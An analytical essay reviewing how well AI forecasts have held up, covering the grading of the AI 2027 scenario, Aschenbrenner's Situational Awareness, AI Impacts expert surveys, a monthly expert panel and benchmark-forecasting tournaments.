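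Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025, this time with coding at the centre. In the scenario's 2025, personal assistants can order a meal but few people use them, while coding agents take instructions through workplace chat and make large code changes on their own. By early 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has almost fully automated coding. Its AI systems then speed up AI research, and within about a year they are far better than the best people at every mental task.

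Lifland explained how the team chose the year in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). When they started writing in early 2024, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, but the team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years. This is consistent with a later median, because someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still see only an even chance by 2030. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would also have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the detailed forecasts published with the story mostly explained its dates rather than determining them.

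To compare the scenario with reality, the authors use a pace multiplier:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the scenario takes to reach a level}}{\text{time reality takes to reach it}}$$

If revenue reaches some level after 12 months in the scenario and after 16 months in reality, the pace is 12/16 = 0.75. A pace of 1 means reality matches the scenario's schedule.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by Lifland and Kokotajlo for AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, put overall progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 32 months (21/0.65), until the end of 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives 33 months after publication in the scenario, would move to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and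 staff to slow down, and adjusting for this moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The average conceals large differences between measures:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, was much too high. The authors expected the best score to rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5 points, to 74.5%. People who answered a survey about 2025 also overestimated progress. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual best was 81%.

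The time horizon, measured here as the length of task that models finish 80% of the time rather than half the time, got two different grades. It was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model in which coding is automated in early 2027. But it was growing only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had shared in April 2025, which contained an error and showed a steeper curve. The first figure is a fairer test of the model, and the second is a fairer test of what the authors told the public.

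Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work, scored worst among the measures of AI research. A grader explained in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that it scored only 17% mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. After the scenario came out, a trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The team then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the start of the year. AI Futures Project thought the score was arguably too harsh, since uplift had clearly grown during the year. The score does show that the team had overestimated how useful coding tools were when it wrote the scenario, which is a different error from misjudging growth.

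The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one would have given higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They sensibly rejected this method because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than what the models could do.

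They judged most of the written descriptions to be on schedule. Coding agents had become more autonomous and perhaps slightly more reliable than expected, though few people seemed to direct them through workplace chat. The leading companies were within about two months of each other, whereas OpenBrain led by three to nine months in the scenario.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written by an outside reader a few months earlier, was more favorable. It concluded that the predictions for August 2025 came true by the end of September, "weeks, not months" late. For SWE-bench Verified, it used an 82% score from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had made several attempts in parallel, with a second program picking the best. As with Codex in 2021, the number of attempts changed the result. Commenters objected to the use of this score and pointed out that a delay of one or two months is large for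 a prediction made only four or five months ahead.

### The August 2026 grade

By August 2026 the official grade had improved. AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. If a pace of 75% continued, companies would be able to fully automate coding in mid-2027.

Part of the improvement probably comes from a change in what the authors counted. They dropped the old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which removed the SWE-bench miss. This is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it makes the figure a poor measure of how well the scenario has done since publication. The February results are still relevant for that purpose.

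The authors now considered their forecast of public attention to AI their largest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They thought people had become more aware of AI, and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. They also marked down the scenario's account of mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. They thought they would have heard if this had happened. The section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up much better.

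AI Futures Project had published no newer grading by late November. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) used the August estimate and called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It also added a newer comparison, based on revenue. The scenario's forecast for the leading AI company was $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, and Anthropic had about $65 billion, already more than the $55 billion forecast for the end of the year.

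Revenue has therefore been higher than the scenario predicted, while benchmark scores and uplift have been lower. A single multiplier is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show which of these measures matters for the scenario's main claim, that AI will soon automate AI research.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had postponed their forecast. In reply, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) listed their past medians and complained that journalists had compared the old most likely year with a new median. The dates had moved later even without that mistake. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier again:

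| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| End of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The rows give dates for different milestones. Lifland's 2030 was for a "superhuman coder", and Kokotajlo's 2028 was for the rapid self-improvement that such a system would start. The later rows are for an "automated coder", which exists once a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers an automated coder slightly easier to achieve than a superhuman coder, so the delay he added to his forecast in 2025 was, if anything, larger than the dates suggest.

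During 2025 Kokotajlo had corrected mistakes in the team's model and taken account of the trial in which AI slowed developers down. In 2026 new measurements suggested that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months rather than five and a half. He also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, a large change based on his personal judgment after Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him.

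In August both moved their dates slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because three extrapolations, from time horizons, uplift and revenue, had given similar answers. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

A median that moves by more than a year and then moves back by a similar amount within months suggests that each new batch of evidence is noisy or that the forecasters gave it too much weight. Either is a reason not to treat any one of these medians as accurate to within a year. Other contributors disagreed by more than a year. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast published with AI 2027, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

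### Situational Awareness after one and two years

In June 2024, between Kokotajlo's two scenarios, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He relied more on trends than on a month-by-month story. In the abstract for a talk at Stanford (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Situational Awareness*, 2024), he called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He assumed that the computing power used in training would grow by half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2) and that better algorithms would contribute as much again, for a combined factor of ten each year.

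He also expected gains from "unhobbling", roughly his word for elicitation, including from turning chatbots into agents. According to *Situational awareness summarized part 1*, the result might look more like a remote worker than "ChatGPT-6", and a company could hire it and put it straight to work.

Delisle (2025) checked the growth rates in *Situational Awareness* against public data after one year and found that they mostly held up, but warned that such estimates are very noisy. Its predictions about what the models would do and how governments would respond took longer to test.

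*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviewed eight major predictions in June 2026. Three were on track: models doing better than college graduates at much office work, the growth in effective computing power, and the rise in investment. The prediction that openly available models would fade was wrong, since the best of them were only about three to six months behind. Two predictions were still open, including human-level AI by 2027. The reviewer noted that coding agents were strong, but nobody had yet shown an AI doing research on its own from start to finish. The other two predictions concerned later years.

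Claude helped substantially with the scorecard's research and drafting, as its author disclosed, following the example of Jamie Harris's evaluation three months earlier. The author took responsibility for the verdicts. Still, two reviews that rely on the same model may share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who each checked the facts.

The scorecard lists revenue as clearly behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year, but it used spring figures that were soon out of date. Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, one month after the scorecard appeared. Whether Aschenbrenner missed also depends on which companies' revenue counts.

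Dubach (2026) checked a longer list in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that eight predictions had come true by May 2026 and eight had failed. Those that came true concerned technology and infrastructure, such as the prediction that electric power rather than chips would limit American data centres. Dubach's examples of the failures are political: a voluntary merger of the AI laboratories, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls.

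All three forecasts were more accurate about technology than about politics and society. Kokotajlo did well on chatbots and badly on propaganda, and AI 2027 was closer on coding than on China or public opinion. Computing power and model performance follow measurable trends, at least for a few years, while a government's response depends on elections and a handful of people.

### Where the method is weak

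Some sentences in a story are too vague to grade. One of the 35 claims in the 2025 grading was "The hype is building", and it's hard to imagine what would have made this false. Even a more definite prediction can be judged both right and wrong. Kokotajlo had written that companies would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024, and the outside grader listed this among his most impressive predictions. In 2026, Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that it hadn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models, and he agreed.

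Some claims are also too easy to get right. AI 2027 describes the written rules AI companies give their models, and its writers admitted that this description was already true when they published it. Counting such claims as correct forecasts overstates the forecaster's accuracy.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have done much of the grading of their own work themselves, and they have a reason to want AI 2027 to look credible. The record doesn't suggest that they inflated their grades. They estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their story, a stricter verdict than the outside reader's few weeks' delay, and they put their individual estimates in a public spreadsheet. Their influence is easier to see in how they framed the results. They described events as roughly on track and adjusted the dates, but a sceptic could have concluded from the same SWE-bench and uplift results that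 the story was failing.

A more basic problem is that a detailed story is very unlikely to come true in every part. If a story makes 35 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. AI 2027 gave its AI systems one specific set of goals, though Lifland, a co-author, recalled thinking that this outcome had a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%.

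Choosing the most likely continuation at each point doesn't produce the most realistic story either. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. An author who picks the most likely outcome each month will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in four years is 1 − 0.97⁴⁸, or about 77%. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more surprises.

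Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* made the related point that a scenario built from the most likely steps tends to run too fast, because delays can be long but no stage can take less than zero time. If a project has four stages, each with a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18, a scenario that gives each stage its most likely length finishes in 24 months. The average is 43 months, and there is only a 13% chance that all four stages take 6 months. This may be one reason why AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures. Another may be that its authors kept the scenario's year when their median forecasts changed.

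Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner's mixed results are closer to a refutation than the tally suggests, because each part of his argument is a premise for the next. This is persuasive for the political conclusions, which depend on the failed predictions about governments and export controls. It is less persuasive against the forecast that models would become useful agents, which depends only on the technical half of his argument.

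A scenario also gives no probabilities for most of its claims, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it or check its calibration. The best remaining test is to compare it with what other people wrote at the same time. In 2021, Kokotajlo asked anyone who later held his story's errors against him to produce an equally detailed story from that year that had proved more accurate. Few people had written one, so his has almost no competitors. People also remember it today partly because so much of it came true.

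### What a story shows that a probability does not

Collier asked Kokotajlo what he gained from telling stories instead of answering narrow questions with probabilities. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that the two methods complement each other and that he encourages everybody to do the usual kind of forecasting. He said that writing out every step can change how plausible the whole scenario seems. Something that sounded absurd may turn out to consist of ordinary steps, or a familiar expectation may have a gap in the story that the author can't fix.

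His co-authors tried to write an ending for AI 2027 in which the world slows AI development for long enough to make it safe, even if that takes much more than a few months. According to Lifland, they could not find a version whose politics seemed realistic to them. A group asked for the probability of such a slowdown might have given a number without noticing what the slowdown would require.

Kokotajlo also argues that writing a story raises questions nobody has thought to ask. When his draft reached 2026, he wondered for the first time what chatbots would say about their own feelings and how companies would react when users kept asking. A forecasting tournament in 2021 could have scored those questions only if an organiser had already thought of them.

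The same applies to agents. In 2021 hardly anyone was asking when developers would link several copies of a model to check each other's work. Kokotajlo thought of this by asking what people would do next with a model that could write. His story gave no probabilities, so a company deciding in 2021 how much to invest in coding agents would still have needed someone to estimate those probabilities.

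## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has collected probabilities of this kind since 2016. It asks AI researchers when computers will be able to do certain tasks, a few of which involve programming. It has kept most of its questions the same, so anyone can compare what researchers expected before and after ChatGPT.

### Turning many answers into one date

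| Survey | Replies | Share of those contacted | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2016 | 352 | 21% | authors at two leading machine learning conferences |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | authors at the same two conferences |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | authors at five conferences and in one journal |

The three main accounts are *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

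Each researcher estimated when four randomly chosen tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get a computer to do each one within a year if it chose to. Only 36 people answered the Python question in 2016, while each task in 2023 had around 250 answers.

AI Impacts put this question in two ways. It asked half of the researchers for years: how long until the task has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible? It asked the other half for probabilities: how likely is the task to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years? Either way, each person supplied three points, and the analysts fitted a smooth curve through them (a gamma distribution, often used for waiting times). They then averaged the curves:

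$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

Here F_i(t) is the probability person i assigns to the task being feasible within t years. The group's date is when the average of these probabilities reaches 50%.

The date when the averaged curve reaches 50% can differ from the median of the researchers' individual dates. Suppose two of five researchers think a task is 90% likely to be feasible within eight years, and the other three think it is 30% likely. The average is 54%, so the group's date falls within eight years, although most of the group expects to wait longer. Similarly, for the Python task in 2016, the plain median was 2026, but the averaged curve reached 50% after 8.2 years, in 2024. People who quote 2026 for this task are using the plain median.

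### Predicted dates and what happened

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with events in 2023. The 2016 dates in the table below are medians from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, based on respondents who were asked to name a year. The other two columns come from Alexander's article.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Year met |
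|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for algorithms like quicksort, a way of sorting lists | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any seen in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Look up simple facts online better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended questions online better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
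| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from video of the screen | 2021 | 2025 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Beat beginners at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

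Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to manage the Python task about five years later than it did. Those surveyed in 2022 predicted that the task would become feasible in 2025, although Codex had already done such tasks in 2021. GitHub made Copilot generally available in the same month the 2022 survey opened.

Some of the researchers may have suspected a trick question or assumed that a task on the list must be harder than it looked. But their forecasts were no better for tasks that had not yet been achieved. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT met five of the milestones, for which the survey's median forecasts had ranged from four to ten years. All nine milestones that the judges counted as met came earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2022 had expected. For each of eight of these, the researchers had put the chance of it being met so soon below 10%.

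Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five for a task of medium difficulty, rather than working out a date. Someone doing this would answer 2021 in 2016 and 2027 in 2022. If everyone had answered this way, the forecast dates would have moved by six years between the two surveys, whereas dates that had been worked out would not have moved at all if nothing had changed in between. The date for the median task moved by three years. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because the numbers of years its members habitually picked happened to suit the next few years.

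The 2023 survey added several tasks closer to what coding agents do. In each, the AI system gets a short description or specification and no further human help:

| Task added in 2023 | When researchers expected an even chance |
|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, including the secure payment system | by 2028 |
| Download an openly available language model and improve it by further training | by 2028 |
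| Find and fix a security flaw in open-source software with over 100,000 users | within ten years |
| Repeat a published machine learning study | in about 12 years (2035) |
| Carry out a new machine learning study and write the paper | in about 19 years (2042) |

Judging by Sumner's port of Bun, building a payment site was very probably feasible by 2026, since it is a much smaller job and the survey allows a laboratory a year to prepare. The port doesn't prove this, because Sumner supervised the agents. The forecasts for research tasks are harder to judge, because the code has to run without errors and the paper also has to satisfy reviewers.

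Researchers surveyed in 2023 also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be fully automated. The most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. At the same time, their forecast for the automation of AI researchers was about 25 years earlier than the 2022 forecast, according to AI Impacts.

### Too late on language and code, too early on games and robots

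The first table shows that the 2016 researchers mostly expected progress on language and programming too late and progress on games and robotics too early, as Planned Obsolescence also noted. They were exactly right about poker, which they expected in 2019, but too early on Angry Birds, which they gave a 90% chance by 2022.

Of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, eight involved playing games or explaining moves in them, and only two involved programming or learning to sort. The emphasis on games was natural in the year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. AI Impacts did not ask about anything like a coding agent, so no respondent gave a date for one.

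Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* evaluates the panel's accuracy. Its analyst judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast had been later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 if every forecast had been sooner by that factor. The analyst concluded that the researchers had done fairly well.

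That may be too generous, because someone who expected nine of the 32 to happen but had no idea which would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. Most of the researchers' success therefore came from getting the total about right. They knew something about the order, since randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, but not enough to do much better than giving every task a 28% chance. The scoring method was somewhat unfair to them, though, because it rounded most forecasts down instead of estimating the exact probability for 2023. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks researchers expected AI to achieve first and those it did achieve first.

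### A change of wording can move a forecast by decades

When people are asked how likely a task is to be feasible by a given year, their answers usually imply later dates than when they are asked which year it will reach a given probability. The two questions should give the same result, because someone who thinks a task has an even chance of being feasible in ten years should say 50% when asked about ten years.

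The forecast for the history essay depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, people asked for a year gave a median of 2023, while people asked for probabilities gave a 25% chance by 2026 and reached 50% in 2036. The averaged curve gave 2026. Alexander called the researchers' accuracy on this milestone "mind-boggling", but he was using the 2023 date. The 2026 date would have looked decent and the 2036 date poor. The Python forecast was 2026 under both wordings.

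The effect is larger for distant events. AI Impacts also asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, people asked for a year put it 17 years away, and people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives both equal weight.

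Forecasts change even more when the question asks about occupations instead of tasks. The 2023 survey's combined date was 2047 for machines that can do every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggested that thinking about particular jobs first, such as surgeon or truck driver, might have made people more cautious, or that some people were predicting when employers would adopt the machines, even though the question told them not to.

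The 69-year gap between the two dates makes it hard to take either literally, but surveys with the same wording can still be compared. The date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also gives 2060, based on a separate survey from late 2019 with somewhat different questions. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved to 2047. Forecasts for the 32 older tasks moved much less. Researchers brought 21 of them forward and put 11 back, and the average change was one year.

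### People who did not reply

About five in six of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey did not answer. That response rate is normal for such a large survey, but those who replied may hold different views from those who did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

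AI Impacts checked whether the researchers who answered its surveys differed from those who did not. In 2016, those who replied had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 years for a sample of those who did not, and had fewer citations. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invited researcher, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). These differences probably biased the forecasts little, because neither experience nor citations had a significant effect on people's dates for high-level machine intelligence in either survey.

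Forecasts varied with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the Asian group's forecast was only 11 years earlier than everyone else's. AI Impacts kept its survey invitations vague so that people with strong views on AI would have less reason to volunteer. It could not check whether people who expected fast progress were more willing to take a survey about AI.

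### Deciding when a task counts as done

Alexander counted the history essay milestone as met in 2023, but Rethink Priorities did not. Its analyst had found no case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks, so he or she asked ChatGPT for 1,200 words on how whaling affected the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. The analyst later thought GPT-4 probably met the standard.

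The researchers' 2022 forecast looks less accurate than the table suggests. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022, and the survey's definition counts a task as feasible up to a year before anyone does it. If GPT-4 could write the essay, the task was already feasible when the researchers predicted it would take three more years, though very few of them could have known this.

Such disputes change the overall score only a little. Reversing the verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game moves raised the 2016 panel's Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21, and later counting the essay as met left it at 0.21. The analyst thought the true number of milestones met could be anywhere from seven to 15, and that uncertainty matters more for claims that the researchers got the total right.

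### A panel that answers every month

AI Impacts asks mostly new people each time, and years can pass between surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to survey the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament on world events.

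For most questions, panellists forecast a number on a fixed date. They give a median, a low figure with a 25% chance that the true value falls below it, and a high figure with a 25% chance that it falls above. These ranges let the institute separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement accounted for about half (51%) of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and individual uncertainty for the rest. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so the disagreement was mostly within each profession.

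The institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in that year, choose each one as the closest match to reality. In the fastest scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose it, but Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would be the closest match. Readers pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the fast scenario thinks it has no chance of winning a majority. The institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the expected share of panellists.

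### First results on coding and long tasks

In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

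The forecast was much too low, but the benchmark is so small that a few problems make a large difference to the percentage. A reader commented that it had 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved problems and the experts' 14% meant about two. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those already solved.

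The panel also forecast time horizons as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In April and May 2026, respondents predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the experts'.

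The same experts gave an even chance that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The experts' forecasts for 2026 and 2030 together imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months, while growth from 3.4 to eight hours by 2030 would mean doubling less than once every two years. Experts may have expected this slowdown in 2027, but it seems at least as likely that they answered differently when asked for a length than when asked for a date, much as respondents do in AI Impacts' surveys.

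The institute published these results in June 2026 as an update of timelines, but the question it had repeated from 2025 was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Respondents rated that impact on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most of their answers changed by less than a point.

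The panel also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in that case expected it in 2050. Including the 20% chance that they would not agree by then, the date by which it is as likely as not to exist is later, perhaps in the late 2050s. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given 2047 for machines that can do everything, including physical work, which should be harder. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason to quote each date with the question that was asked.

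### Early results favour the optimists

Surveys show how widely opinions differ and how they change, but their accuracy can be measured only once questions resolve, and the first questions to resolve are not a fair sample. In 2025, for example, the panel was asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, and six were unsolved at the time. The median expert said 60%, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. The question can resolve before 2040 only if the answer is yes. In that case the Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.16 for a forecast of 60%, 0.04 for 81% and 0.49 for 30%, so an early resolution would favour the experts who expected most from AI.

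A question about whether something will happen by a deadline, such as whether a benchmark score will reach some level by 2030, can resolve as yes at any time but can't resolve as no until the deadline. If a panel answered a hundred such questions with perfect calibration, all of those that resolved in the first year would still be yes, and the panel would seem to have been too cautious.

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is harder to dismiss, because the experts were predicting a score for the following year and GPT-5.2 more than doubled their forecast within weeks. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the next section covers. But a record score can only rise, so a quantity that can move either way is a better test of calibration. One example is the share of new employees at 15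 large technology companies who have at most a year's experience, which the median expert expected to stay near 7% in 2026.

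## Forecasting tournaments with scored answers

Most survey questions take years to resolve. Forecasting tournaments shorten this wait by asking mainly about the next year or two and scoring participants once the outcomes are known. IARPA, a research agency of the United States intelligence services, funded the best-known tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that tournament showed that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that do much better than simple baselines.

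Three tournaments since 2021 have scored forecasts about AI, but only the latest has produced results about programming. The other two covered forecasts of AI performance in mathematics, exam knowledge and reading. The systems that improved at these were the same kind of language models that learned to write code.

### The 2021 contest on Hypermind

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up the first contest in mid-2021 on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Four of his six questions asked for the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years, so the average participant earned about $20 per benchmark per year.

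Two of the benchmarks were for language models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in a wide range of subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and GPT-3 had scored 44%. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high school students, without answer choices. The best model had solved about 7% of them. Computer science students who had an hour for 20 problems and no calculator solved between 40% and 90%.

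The forecasters expected the best systems to score 57% on MMLU and 13% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual scores were 68% and 50%. Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had expected 52% on MATH by 2025. Even that surprised Steinhardt, who wrote in 2021 that his own range for 2025 might not have reached 50%.

The jump on MATH came from a single paper about Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. The paper appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, although the paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had published two days later, the question could have resolved at 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Their forecast for June 2023 was only 21%, so it would still have been too low.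 The MMLU result did not depend on this paper, so it is better evidence that the forecasters underestimated language models.

The forecasters did not underestimate AI in general. On a test of recognising actions in videos, the best system scored 75%, against a forecast of 73%. On a test of recognising images altered to fool the system, the best score was 67%, below the forecast of 70%.

Low pay may have contributed to the errors, and so may Hypermind's entry form, which limited how wide a range people could give. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, whose members could enter any range they liked. They gave only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be above 50%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

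### The same questions a year later

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, at the 66th. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt judges this a good performance but notes that it rests on only two results. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's results would be spread evenly over all percentiles, so two results near the middle could easily be luck.

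Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so his reasoning can be checked as well as his forecast. He had listed several ways that models could improve on MATH, including training on more mathematics and better methods of choosing among a model's answers, and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 19. He later attributed about eight points to training the model on its own worked solutions that had reached correct answers, five to GPT-4's size, and most of the rest to a better balance between size and training data. He had expected most of these factors, but had forgotten that new models usually train on more data than old ones and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respect.

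The MATH result also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the record score described a better method for choosing among many answers, which would have added about ten points, but that method used training data the rules excluded. Within weeks, a version of GPT-4 that could run programs reached 84.3%, and readers disagreed about whether a system with a calculator should count.

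Other people forecast the same scores at about the same time. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was slightly more accurate than Steinhardt's. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, even though their forecasts closed a month after he had published his. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%. The actual score of 86.4% was far outside Hypermind's range, as the MMLU result had been in the first year.

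One participant later commented that they had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Part of the progress that forecasters call unpredictable is progress that a company has already made but not announced.

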